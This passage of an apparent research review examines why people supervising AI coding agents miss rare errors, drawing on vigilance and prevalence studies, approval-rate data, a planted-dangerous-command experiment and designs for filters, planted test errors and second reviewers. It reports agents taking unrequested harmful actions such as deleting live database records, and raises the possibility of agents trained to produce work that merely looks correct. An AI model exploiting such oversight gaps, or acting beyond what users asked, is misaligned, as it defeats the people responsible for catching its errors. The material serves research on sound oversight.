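Wickens and colleagues, who had helped establish the trade-off, replied in 2020 that this was not a proper test. They objected to the type of automation and to how the researchers had measured operators' awareness of what was happening. They also thought the study might have had too few participants to detect an effect, and argued that the operators' own ratings did support the trade-off.

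Given these criticisms, the lack of a harmful effect is weak evidence that skilled crews are immune to complacency. The experiment also varied how much of the job the automation did, not how reliable it was, so it cannot show whether crews check a machine less when it seldom fails.

### Which differences between jobs matter?

The table compares the original laboratory task with the jobs that have the best field data.

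| | Clock Test | Breast screening | Airport baggage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace | The clock | Mostly the reader | The officer, under pressure from queues |
| Length of session | 2 hours | Often under 30 minutes, but sometimes over 2 hours | Usually about 20 minutes |
| How long the signal lasts | A moment | Until the reader decides | Until the officer decides, sometimes with a time limit |
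| Feedback | Usually none | Delayed, through audits and later diagnoses | Immediate for added weapons |
| Second check | None | Another reader examines every case | A manual search of rejected bags |
| Change in hits | Clear fall | Small fall in Norway, no significant change in England | Small fall, steeper under heavy workloads |

Pacing has the most support as an explanation. In all three airport studies, the decline was steeper, or appeared only, when officers examined more bags per minute. A laboratory experiment shows one way this could happen. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) gave students a 40-minute task in which half had to compare letters with a combination held in memory. These students' performance declined more than the others' only when the researchers applied a response deadline in their analysis. A deadline can turn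 a slow answer into a miss, whereas a radiologist who slows down slightly can take longer over the mammogram.

Persistent signals probably help too, since Broadbent found that detection did not decline in laboratory tasks when the signal stayed present. But no field study has compared brief and lasting signals in the same job. Persistence cannot fully prevent the decline, since officers caught fewer weapons over time even though the X-ray normally stayed on the screen until they decided.

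In the English results, readers showed no clear loss of detection even after two hours. Short sessions therefore cannot explain the results, but the readers' freedom to take breaks might. Readers who stop when they feel tired add no tired decisions to the data, so the results may not apply to someone who must keep watching until the end of a shift. The airport officers with longer sessions reported more engagement than the others, but the study changed both the length of sessions and the freedom to end them, and these officers may have felt more involved in the research.

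Feedback reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments, but no field study has isolated its effect. Airport officers learned immediately whether they had caught an added weapon, yet their detection still declined. English radiologists usually waited much longer to learn of a missed cancer and showed no clear decline. Immediate feedback is therefore not enough to prevent a decline, and it may not be necessary.

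Expertise may help radiologists stay attentive, but this is conjecture. English readers must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention that experienced security-camera operators were less prone to a decline when they reviewed a test film. But airport officers and the radar operators over the Bay of Biscay were also trained. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* suggests that fatigue may affect recalls differently depending on a radiologist's experience, which is a reason to compare novices and experts in the same job before drawing a conclusion. The idea that radiologists stay attentive because they care about their patients is also conjecture, since none of these studies measured or changed their motivation.

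The 2024 analysis included only first readers' decisions, made before the second reader gave an opinion, so second opinions do not explain why readers' detection held up in England. Knowing that a colleague will look at the same mammogram could still make someone more careful or less, but every reader in the English trial worked under this arrangement, so the data cannot show which. Even if the arrangement does not improve either reader's attention, the second reader can find a cancer that the first missed.

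## What does this predict for people supervising AI agents?

Someone supervising an AI agent may have to judge a one-line command, a plan or several hundred lines of code. They can watch the agent while it works, approve individual actions, or review the result afterwards. These jobs differ in pace, how long an error stays visible and how often errors occur, so the vigilance decrement, the prevalence effect and complacency should affect them to different degrees.

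Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run software from instructions in ordinary language. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### Three ways to supervise an agent

A person watching an agent live sees a stream of commands, file changes and messages at a pace the agent sets. The text usually remains in a log, but by the time the person scrolls back to a mistake, the agent has already acted on it. Nearly every step may be correct, and a wrong one can look ordinary until something breaks. These conditions resemble those of the Clock Test, so someone who watches for half an hour will probably detect fewer errors towards the end. Unlike Mackworth's participants, though, the supervisor is free to do something else.

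When a person approves an agent's individual actions, such as running a command, the agent stops before each one and asks for permission. The prompt stays on the screen until the person answers, so a brief lapse in attention delays the answer instead of causing a miss. But the agent does nothing while it waits, which gives the person a reason to answer quickly. Dangerous commands are rare, and a mistaken approval often brings no feedback, because a command that copies a password to a stranger's server can finish without any visible sign of harm. We should therefore expect people to miss many dangerous commands from the start, and to read the prompts less carefully as they see more safe ones. It is harder to predict whether time alone will make them worse, because the prompts persist but the person may answer dozens of similar ones in a row.

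Reviewing finished code is more like breast screening, because the code stays available for as long as the reviewer wants and the reviewer can usually take a break. English radiologists working under similar conditions showed no clear loss of detection after two hours, so a decline over time is least certain here. The predicted effects of rare errors and reduced checking are better supported, because neither depends on a moving display. Automated tests reveal some errors immediately, but a fault they don't cover may surface months later, when nobody connects it with the review.

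How often a supervisor encounters errors depends on how much work they judge at once. Suppose that one line of code in 1,000 is wrong and that errors occur independently. About 39 percent of 500-line changes will then contain at least one error. A supervisor who judges each change as a whole will encounter errors often, which should weaken the prevalence effect, while one who approves small actions one at a time will hardly ever encounter an error.

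| | Watching live | Approving actions | Reviewing finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the error stays visible | Briefly, though a log remains | Until the person answers | As long as the reviewer wants |
| Who sets the pace | The agent | The person, while the agent waits | The reviewer, within deadlines |
| How rare errors are | Very rare per step | Very rare per prompt | Less rare per finished piece |
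| Feedback | Only when something visibly fails | Usually none | Quick from tests, late or never for other faults |
| Other work | Often | The project the agent is helping with | The reviewer's own work and other reviews |
| Decline with time | Likely if the person keeps watching | Possible | Least certain |
| More misses because errors are rare | Likely | Likely | Likely when few pieces contain errors |
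| Less checking of a reliable agent | Likely | Likely | Likely |

All three jobs involve reading for meaning, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much detection declines in such tasks. The predictions in the table therefore need to be tested on people supervising AI agents.

### Do people keep watching?

People usually monitor agents live in short stretches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions with its AI, Claude, defines a turn as the time from when Claude Code starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is too short for a vigilance decrement, though someone who supervises one turn after another for hours could still tire. In January 2026, roughly the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, a cutoff that had nearly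 doubled in three months. If someone is watching, that is long enough for most of the decline found in laboratories.

Interviews suggest that people often don't watch an agent while it works. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without careful evaluation. One gave an agent a task, did something else and came back to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked, much like the students who turned on a video lecture during a monitoring task. A third had checked the AI's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. People who look away like this will miss errors even before their attention has had time to decline.

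Reading everything the agents write may also be impractical. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes five agents that worked together to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A supervisor could therefore fall behind without being complacent.

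In Anthropic's usage data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

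Interruptions are a poor measure of how well people catch errors. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Interruptions should also rise automatically when people turn off approvals, because someone who dislikes an action can no longer refuse it at a prompt and has to interrupt instead.

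The rise in automatic approval is more direct evidence that experienced users check individual actions less, but it doesn't show that the agent's reliability caused the change. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the beginning, and some of the rise may come from users gradually changing default settings they never liked. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer interventions, so this drop could reflect sensible supervision as easily as complacency.

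People also seem to supervise complex tasks less closely. Among companies that build their own agents on Claude, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. If complex tasks produce more errors or more serious ones, they should receive more checks. But Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It estimates that only 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, so a supervisor who could identify those in advance might check them all with little effort. These figures rely on Claude's classifications, and for privacy reasons Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

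### What does a high approval rate show?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people approve 93 percent of the agent's requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent and suggests that many users click through the prompts by reflex.

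People supervising AI agents may well miss dangerous requests, but the approval rate alone cannot show whether they do. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those five and approves 99.5 percent. A second reviewer never notices danger but refuses 30 safe requests because she would prefer a different approach. Her approval rate is 97 percent, which makes her look more careful than the perfect reviewer even though she approved all five dangerous requests.

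An automated reviewer that cannot get bored also approves nearly everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in place of the user. According to OpenAI, it approves around 99 percent of the requests it reviews. Some of those approvals may be wrong, and Claude Code's users see different requests, so 99 percent is not a target for human reviewers. But it does show that a reviewer can read every request and still approve almost all of them.

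The contrast with plans is more informative. Claude Code can present a whole plan before it starts work, which Anthropic introduced partly because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests, which suggests that they do read plans. However, the difference does not measure how much less carefully they read commands, because a plan gives them much more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because they want a different feature.

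Users' settings are better evidence of reduced checking, because they record decisions to stop receiving prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. This may be reasonable for someone working on a disposable copy of a project, where even a disastrous command would do little harm, but the settings do not show how many users were working that way.

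### One dangerous command

To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm because only the text was different.

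The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands overall. They refused about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest available test of whether people get worse at reviewing an agent's actions during a session. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands and did equally well early and late, so the late commands were probably no harder to recognise as dangerous.

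The result still has several possible explanations. People who saw the dangerous prompt later had both worked longer and seen more safe requests, as in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment with an early or late failure. A rest before the dangerous prompt would help separate the effects of the two.

Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who saw it after 50 others may have been people who clicked through prompts quickly from the start. Anthropic also does not report how often testers refused safe commands. Without this false-alarm rate, we cannot tell whether testers became more reluctant to refuse anything or stopped reading.

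The low rate of refusal at the start is harder to attribute to tiredness. The prevalence effect would predict it, since each tester saw one dangerous command among many safe ones, but the experiment had no comparison group for whom dangerous commands were common. The testers were also working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so some may have noticed the command and decided that it didn't matter. Anthropic accepts that someone who carefully reviews and approves every action by hand may do better than its automated checker, so 13.6 percent is not a limit on what people can achieve.

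People supervising AI agents miss harmful actions in real projects. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. An AI model graded the harm. The sample included only flagged sessions, so 6.3 percent is not the rate for ordinary ones.

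Anthropic published these results to justify making its automated checker the default, so a replication by someone without a product to promote would be valuable. In a comment on the announcement, also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), the software developer Simon Willison agreed that frequently asking people to approve actions does not make them behave safely. But he asked for more independent confirmation of the company's other claim, that the checker stops attacks hidden in material an agent reads.

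### When a third of the commands are dangerous

The 2026 blog post *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an informal experiment in which threats were common. Players of a browser game allowed or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock, and about 34 percent of the commands were threats. Over more than 40,000 runs, the average player missed one threat in three.

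Anthropic's testers missed more than six in seven. The difference between them and the players fits the prevalence effect, but it could have other causes, because the players knew they were looking for threats, judged different commands, and had volunteered for a game. The players' misses fell over the first few commands and then rose towards the end of a run. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the rise, since a run averaged only about ten decisions. According to the post, players may have rushed as time ran out.

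The game also recorded false alarms. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Many of the others had such a low threshold for blocking commands that the agent could get little done. Players blocked a routine command for clearing out old files 45 percent of the time, probably because it resembles one that can erase a whole disk.

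Players caught obviously destructive commands most reliably, missing only 12 percent of them. They most often missed a command to run a script with an innocent name, which 65 percent of players approved. The agent's history log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server, but even an alert person who read only the command would see no sign of danger.

### Code that looks right

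The clearest evidence on finished work comes from an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which 36 people who knew at least basic Python used an agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with an obvious mistake that failed the automatic checks, and one with a defect that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

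In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each case, which shows where the 43 failures occurred.

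| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Few of the failures came from not checking at all. In 28 of the 43 tasks, people did extra checks that could not have exposed the defect. A stricter cutoff cannot explain these failures, because the participants had no evidence to weigh. A momentary lapse cannot explain them either, because the code stayed on the screen throughout. A persistent signal helps only if the person can recognise it or knows how to expose it.

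This makes it hard to judge reviewers from activity records. People who fixed the defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not, although some of the extra time presumably went to making the fix. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who counted keystrokes or test runs could mistake the more careful reviewers for the less careful ones.

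The experiment provides little evidence about rare defects, because four of the six functions contained one or more. Research on prevalence suggests that people would miss a larger share of defects if the agent were usually right, but we cannot estimate how much larger from these data. The overall fix rate also depends on which defects the researchers chose. Participants succeeded in 9 of 12 attempts to fix one defect, but in only 1 of 12 attempts to fix another.

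Detection improved during the session, which is the opposite of a vigilance decrement. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, while their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had performed, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. Practice may have helped too. The improvement suggests that people can check more effectively when they learn about their mistakes, but it does not show that attention stays steady during a long review.

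Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The researchers cautiously suggest that a failure briefly renews people's attention and that one success is enough to undo the effect.

The rest of their data cast doubt on the idea that the extra care after a visible failure simply wore off. Participants fixed about 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so detection should have returned to about that level, but it fell to 9 percent. The increase from 39 to 50 percent immediately after a failure is also small enough to be chance. The 9 percent figure comes from 11 tasks done by only six people, so it may reflect who they were or which functions they got.

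### Right answers from the wrong method

Even a thorough check of the result can miss an error in how the agent produced it. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The researchers expected it to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic test. The researchers found the error only when they examined the agent's steps.

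Another mistake was hard to see even on a graph. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between the two without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the program will still run without an error message.

Passi and Singh also argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Their cases do not compare how people supervised agents of different reliability, so they do not test this claim. They do show that a reviewer who looks only at results cannot see some errors, whether rare or common.

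As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have randomly varied how often an agent makes mistakes and measured how well people catch them. None seems to have randomly varied how long people spend reviewing an agent's work, either. Anthropic's comparison of early and late prompts comes closest to the second kind of experiment, but it concerns approvals, not finished work. The predictions about rarity and reduced checking therefore still rest mainly on research with X-rays, gauges and flight simulators. To test them, an experimenter would have to give different groups agents with different error rates, use the same defects in each group and record what people inspected. Otherwise, a higher miss rate could come from rarity, less checking or harder defects.

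### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, predict that over longer periods "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who hand work to an agent get less practice doing it themselves and gradually lose the knowledge they need to notice the agent's mistakes. The agent also produces more than they can read and asks for so many approvals that they stop thinking about each one. When it finally makes a serious error, they are poorly prepared to step in.

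Skill loss differs from a vigilance decrement because rest would not restore the ability of someone who had not programmed for a year. It also differs from complacency because a person could check everything their instructions required and still not know enough to recognise a fault.

Evidence about supervising AI agents specifically is fairly limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite developers who say that supervising agents is tedious and that they feel distant from the code they have to review. These accounts show that people take shortcuts and find the work dull, but not that they have become worse at supervising.

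Other parts of the argument draw on activities that don't involve supervising AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model, but connectivity doesn't measure how well someone catches errors. The central idea comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators out of practice for the moments when they have to take over. It is reasonable to expect something similar with agents, but this is an inference from older machines. The position paper describes no study that measured the same people's ability to catch agents' errors before and after months of supervision.

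The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support to the idea that supervisors would probably miss more errors if they lost their programming skills. Self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. But participants with more experience using agents did no worse than the others. This is weak evidence against a loss of skill, because there were only 36 participants and the heaviest users may have started as better programmers.

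The phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" also combines delegating work with checking it, and the two need not go together. People lose practice by delegating the work, not by checking it. A programmer who wrote code in the morning and reviewed an agent's code in the afternoon might keep her skills, and might even learn from the review. Most of the evidence in the position paper concerns the effects of delegation or using AI in general.

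Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, and because agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but that does not show that people cannot adapt. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* nearly doubled their detection rate after seeing their results once. Supervisors in ordinary jobs may improve much less, because many of their mistakes are never discovered.

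Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor supervision could affect the agents. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate AI. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for work that looks convincing instead of work that is correct. They present this as a possibility and do not show that it has happened. If it did happen, more of the remaining errors would be ones that reviewers tend to overlook.

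## What helps people catch rare errors?

A measure that addresses one cause of missed errors may not address another. A break can restore attention, but it doesn't make errors more common or give people a reason to check a machine that rarely fails. Most of the evidence here also comes from tasks without AI agents.

### Breaks, rotation and rewards

Half an hour of rest fully restored performance in Mackworth's Clock Test, but breaks made less difference to trained airport officers. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which 71 officers searched X-rays of bags for an hour. Some took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, while others worked straight through. The breaks had no significant effect on hits or sensitivity. The officers without breaks kept up their performance for the full hour,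 but they reported more distress. At least one bag in eight contained a weapon, so the result may not apply when signals are much rarer. Breaks this frequent take up a third of the officers' time.

Many airports rotate officers to another job instead. Buser and colleagues' field study found no benefit from limiting sessions to 20 minutes, but officers in the longer sessions could stop when they felt tired, so rotation may still help people who cannot. Helton and Russell's students recovered more from a short rest than from another demanding task, so a reviewer who switches from one AI agent to another may get little relief. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation and shifts for people overseeing agents, but do not test these measures in their position paper. Changing reviewers in the middle of a long task also creates extra work, because the new reviewer has to find out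 what the agent has already done.

Money can prevent a decline during a short watch, depending on how it is offered. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) showed people photographs that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. People had to press a key for city scenes, which made up 90 percent of the photographs, but not for mountains. They started each task with $18. In one version, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed the key for a mountain. In the other, they would lose the whole $18 if they pressed it for a single mountain with a green border. The researchers told people this mountain could appear at any time, but it always came after ten minutes.

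Each person did two tasks. The table gives the average change in d′ per minute over the first ten minutes.

| First task | Change per minute | Second task | Change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| One large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| No money at stake | −0.11 | One large loss | −0.003 |
| One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

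All three groups that faced the large loss in their second task kept up their performance. The group that had small losses in its second task still declined, so practice alone does not explain the result. With small losses, people have less left to lose as the task goes on, but the threat of losing everything stays the same until the marked mountain appears. The result supports the opportunity-cost explanation of the vigilance decrement. However, the groups had only 17 or 18 people each, and the large loss had inconsistent effects in the first task.

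An employer could imitate the large loss by making a bonus depend on one unannounced test. But one test is a poor measure of how carefully someone works, because a careful reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors would still lose the bonus one time in ten.

The evidence on feedback is mixed. In an earlier study by the same group, people who could earn money were more accurate than those who could not, but their accuracy declined just as fast, even when the researchers regularly showed them how much they had earned. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that feedback reduced the decline, though the benefit depended on people's cognitive ability. The closest evidence involving AI agents is that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved after seeing their first results, but this may be due to practice.

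### Making errors seem more common

Feedback after every item may make the prevalence effect worse, because a reviewer who learns after nearly every approval that she was right also learns that errors almost never happen. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity raised people's cutoff by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. The shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every picture than in those that gave none. That difference is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.9, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. Feedback summaries after a block of pictures had no clear effect, but all the data on them came from a single publication.

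Wolfe and colleagues tried seven measures against the prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of pictures in which targets were common and people received feedback.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment in which people searched 1,000 X-rays of luggage, 2 percent of which contained a target, without feedback. Between these, they searched ten bursts of 40 X-rays, half of which contained a target, with feedback. Their miss rate was no higher for the rare targets than for the common ones. False alarms also rose and sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts mainly made people more willing to report a target. In later experiments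 with airport officers and with cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, the bursts also increased sensitivity.

The bursts added 400 X-rays to a workload of 1,000. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen pictures, so an employer would have to repeat the bursts often.

Scattering the test pictures at random among the ordinary ones seems to work as well as showing them in one burst. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search 250 pictures for a letter T, which appeared in 10 percent of them. Adding 50 test pictures with feedback increased hits by about the same amount with either arrangement. In another experiment, 32 people searched for either a T or an O. Adding 50 test pictures to 150 ordinary ones raised the hit rate on the ordinary pictures from 68.0 to 75.6 percent.

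Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to better sensitivity because false alarms did not rise. But people made so few false alarms that a looser cutoff could have increased hits without noticeably increasing false alarms. Eye tracking provides better evidence that people were searching differently. They looked first at objects that resembled the target they had often seen in test pictures, but they did not look at more objects before giving up.

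However, when all the test pictures contained one of the two targets, people got no better at finding the other. If the same is true of people supervising AI agents, planting commands that delete files may help them notice other deletions but not a leaked password. An employer would need to plant many kinds of error, and could still miss the kind that the agent eventually makes.

Airports already insert weapon images into X-rays, but Buser reports that only about 1 to 4 percent of X-rays contain one. In two experiments by Becker and colleagues, between a sixth and a quarter of the pictures were tests. The airports' lower rate takes less time but may also do less to counter the effect of rarity.

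Buser found that even a minimally reliable measure of an officer's performance needs about 100 added weapons, or 2,500 to 10,000 bags at these rates. The pictures also have to look real, because officers could otherwise learn to spot flaws in the image without getting better at recognising weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked officers to judge a sample of the pictures, and officers rated some as unrealistic.

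Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, another task or more training. They acknowledge that employers could misuse the resulting records to monitor workers. A planted error must also never take effect if a reviewer misses it. Anthropic's coding study used a harmless planted command to measure how well people reviewed, so it does not show whether planting errors would make them review better.

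### Getting people to check a reliable machine

Someone who has stopped checking a machine may start again after doing its job for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using a flight simulation similar to the one in the 1993 experiments. The automation monitored the engine for three half-hour sessions. One group took over this job for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. People in another group did so only if they had been missing too many of the automation's failures, and the remaining participants never did.

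All the groups caught few failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. Two groups then handled every malfunction themselves for a period, and afterward both caught significantly more failures than people who had left the automation on throughout. The manual period may have got people back into the habit of looking at the engine display. It also gave them more malfunctions to catch, which may partly explain the improvement.

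The drawback is that people lose the automation's help for ten minutes while they still have everything else to do. With a coding agent, the equivalent would be for programmers to write some of the code themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to preserve people's skills. But the benefit may be smaller for programmers because writing code differs from reviewing it, whereas people in the flight simulation watched the same display with and without the automation.

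Training can also let people experience the machine's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people manage a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some had seen the aid make mistakes during training. The researchers measured complacency directly by recording how much of the relevant information each person examined before accepting a diagnosis.

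People who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis. An employer could provide similar training at little cost by showing new reviewers real mistakes that their AI agent has made. The experiment cannot show whether the extra caution would last through months of correct output.

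Accountability can also encourage people to check. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) studied people who used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss events that the aid did not report and less likely to follow its wrong instructions.

To get this benefit, an employer has to hold reviewers accountable for accuracy. Judging them by how many items they approve per hour gives them a reason to check less. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the agent's work. This would rule out the usual arrangement for coding agents, in which the person who approves an action wants the project finished.

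Greater effort does not necessarily remove the effect of rarity. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, Becker and colleagues found that filming people as they searched improved detection overall but did not reduce the prevalence effect. Interest in the task may help more. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a smaller effect when people were more intrinsically motivated. False feedback, such as telling people they had missed targets when they had not, also helped. But an employer who used it would be deceiving reviewers, who might stop believing any feedback once they found out.

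### Does a second reviewer double detection?

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60 percent of an agent's errors. If they miss errors independently, the second catches 60 percent of the 40 percent that the first missed, so together they catch 84 percent. Two reviewers working separately can be expected to catch more than this only if they tend to miss different errors.

However, reviewers often find the same errors difficult. Suppose half the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each of two reviewers catches 90 percent of the obvious ones and 30 percent of the subtle ones. Each reviewer catches 60 percent of all errors. Together they catch 99 percent of the obvious errors and 51 percent of the subtle ones, or 75 percent overall, so doubling the amount of reviewing catches a quarter more errors.

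Experiments on double reading have produced conflicting results. Chen and Howe cite Wolfe and colleagues' finding that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too, but Becker and colleagues cite a study in which a second reader reduced the prevalence effect. The difficulty of the targets may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Errors in visual search*, people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look has a good chance of finding them. They are more likely to miss hard-to-see targets on every look.

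Two programmers who run the same tests will both miss any defect that those tests cannot expose. The second would probably help more by using a different method, such as examining the agent's steps while the first tests the result.

Chen and Howe tested whether an employer could replace a second searcher with added test images. In one arrangement, two people independently searched each image for a target, which appeared in 4 percent of images, and a third person settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target to 44 percent. A pair of reviewers then checked the single searcher's reports.

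In the version with simulated tumours, the added images increased both hits and false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same as with two readers. Chen and Howe therefore did not recommend a clinical trial. But the experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

### Letting a filter choose what people review

An automatic filter can reduce the number of actions a person has to review and make errors more common among them. Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions and makes an error in one out of 1,000. A filter flags 90 percent of the errors and 1 percent of the correct actions, and a person reviews only the flagged ones.

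| | Errors | Correct actions | Share that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 99,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | About 1 in 12 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | About 1 in 9,900 |

The reviewer now has 1,089 actions to check. If she catches 80 percent of the errors among them, she finds 72 and misses 18. She never sees another ten because the filter removed them, so 28 errors go uncaught in total. Without the filter, she would have to catch 72 percent of the errors while reviewing all 100,000 actions to do as well.

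The calculation holds only if she takes the flags seriously. Eleven out of 12 flagged actions are correct, so she could get into the habit of dismissing them. If her catch rate fell to 50 percent, 55 errors would escape. A more reliable agent would make this problem worse. If it made one error in 10,000 actions, the same filter would flag nine errors and about 1,000 correct actions, so only about one flagged action in 112 would be an error. Engineers could make the filter flag fewer correct actions, but it would then miss more errors unless they also made it better at recognising them.

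The ten unflagged errors are a separate problem. The reviewer has good reason to ignore unflagged actions, since she would have to check about 9,900 of them to find each error. An employer who tells her to concentrate on the flagged actions but stay alert to the rest gives her conflicting instructions, like those in Parasuraman's flight simulation. It would be clearer to decide whether anyone is responsible for the unflagged actions and, if so, to give that person time to examine them.

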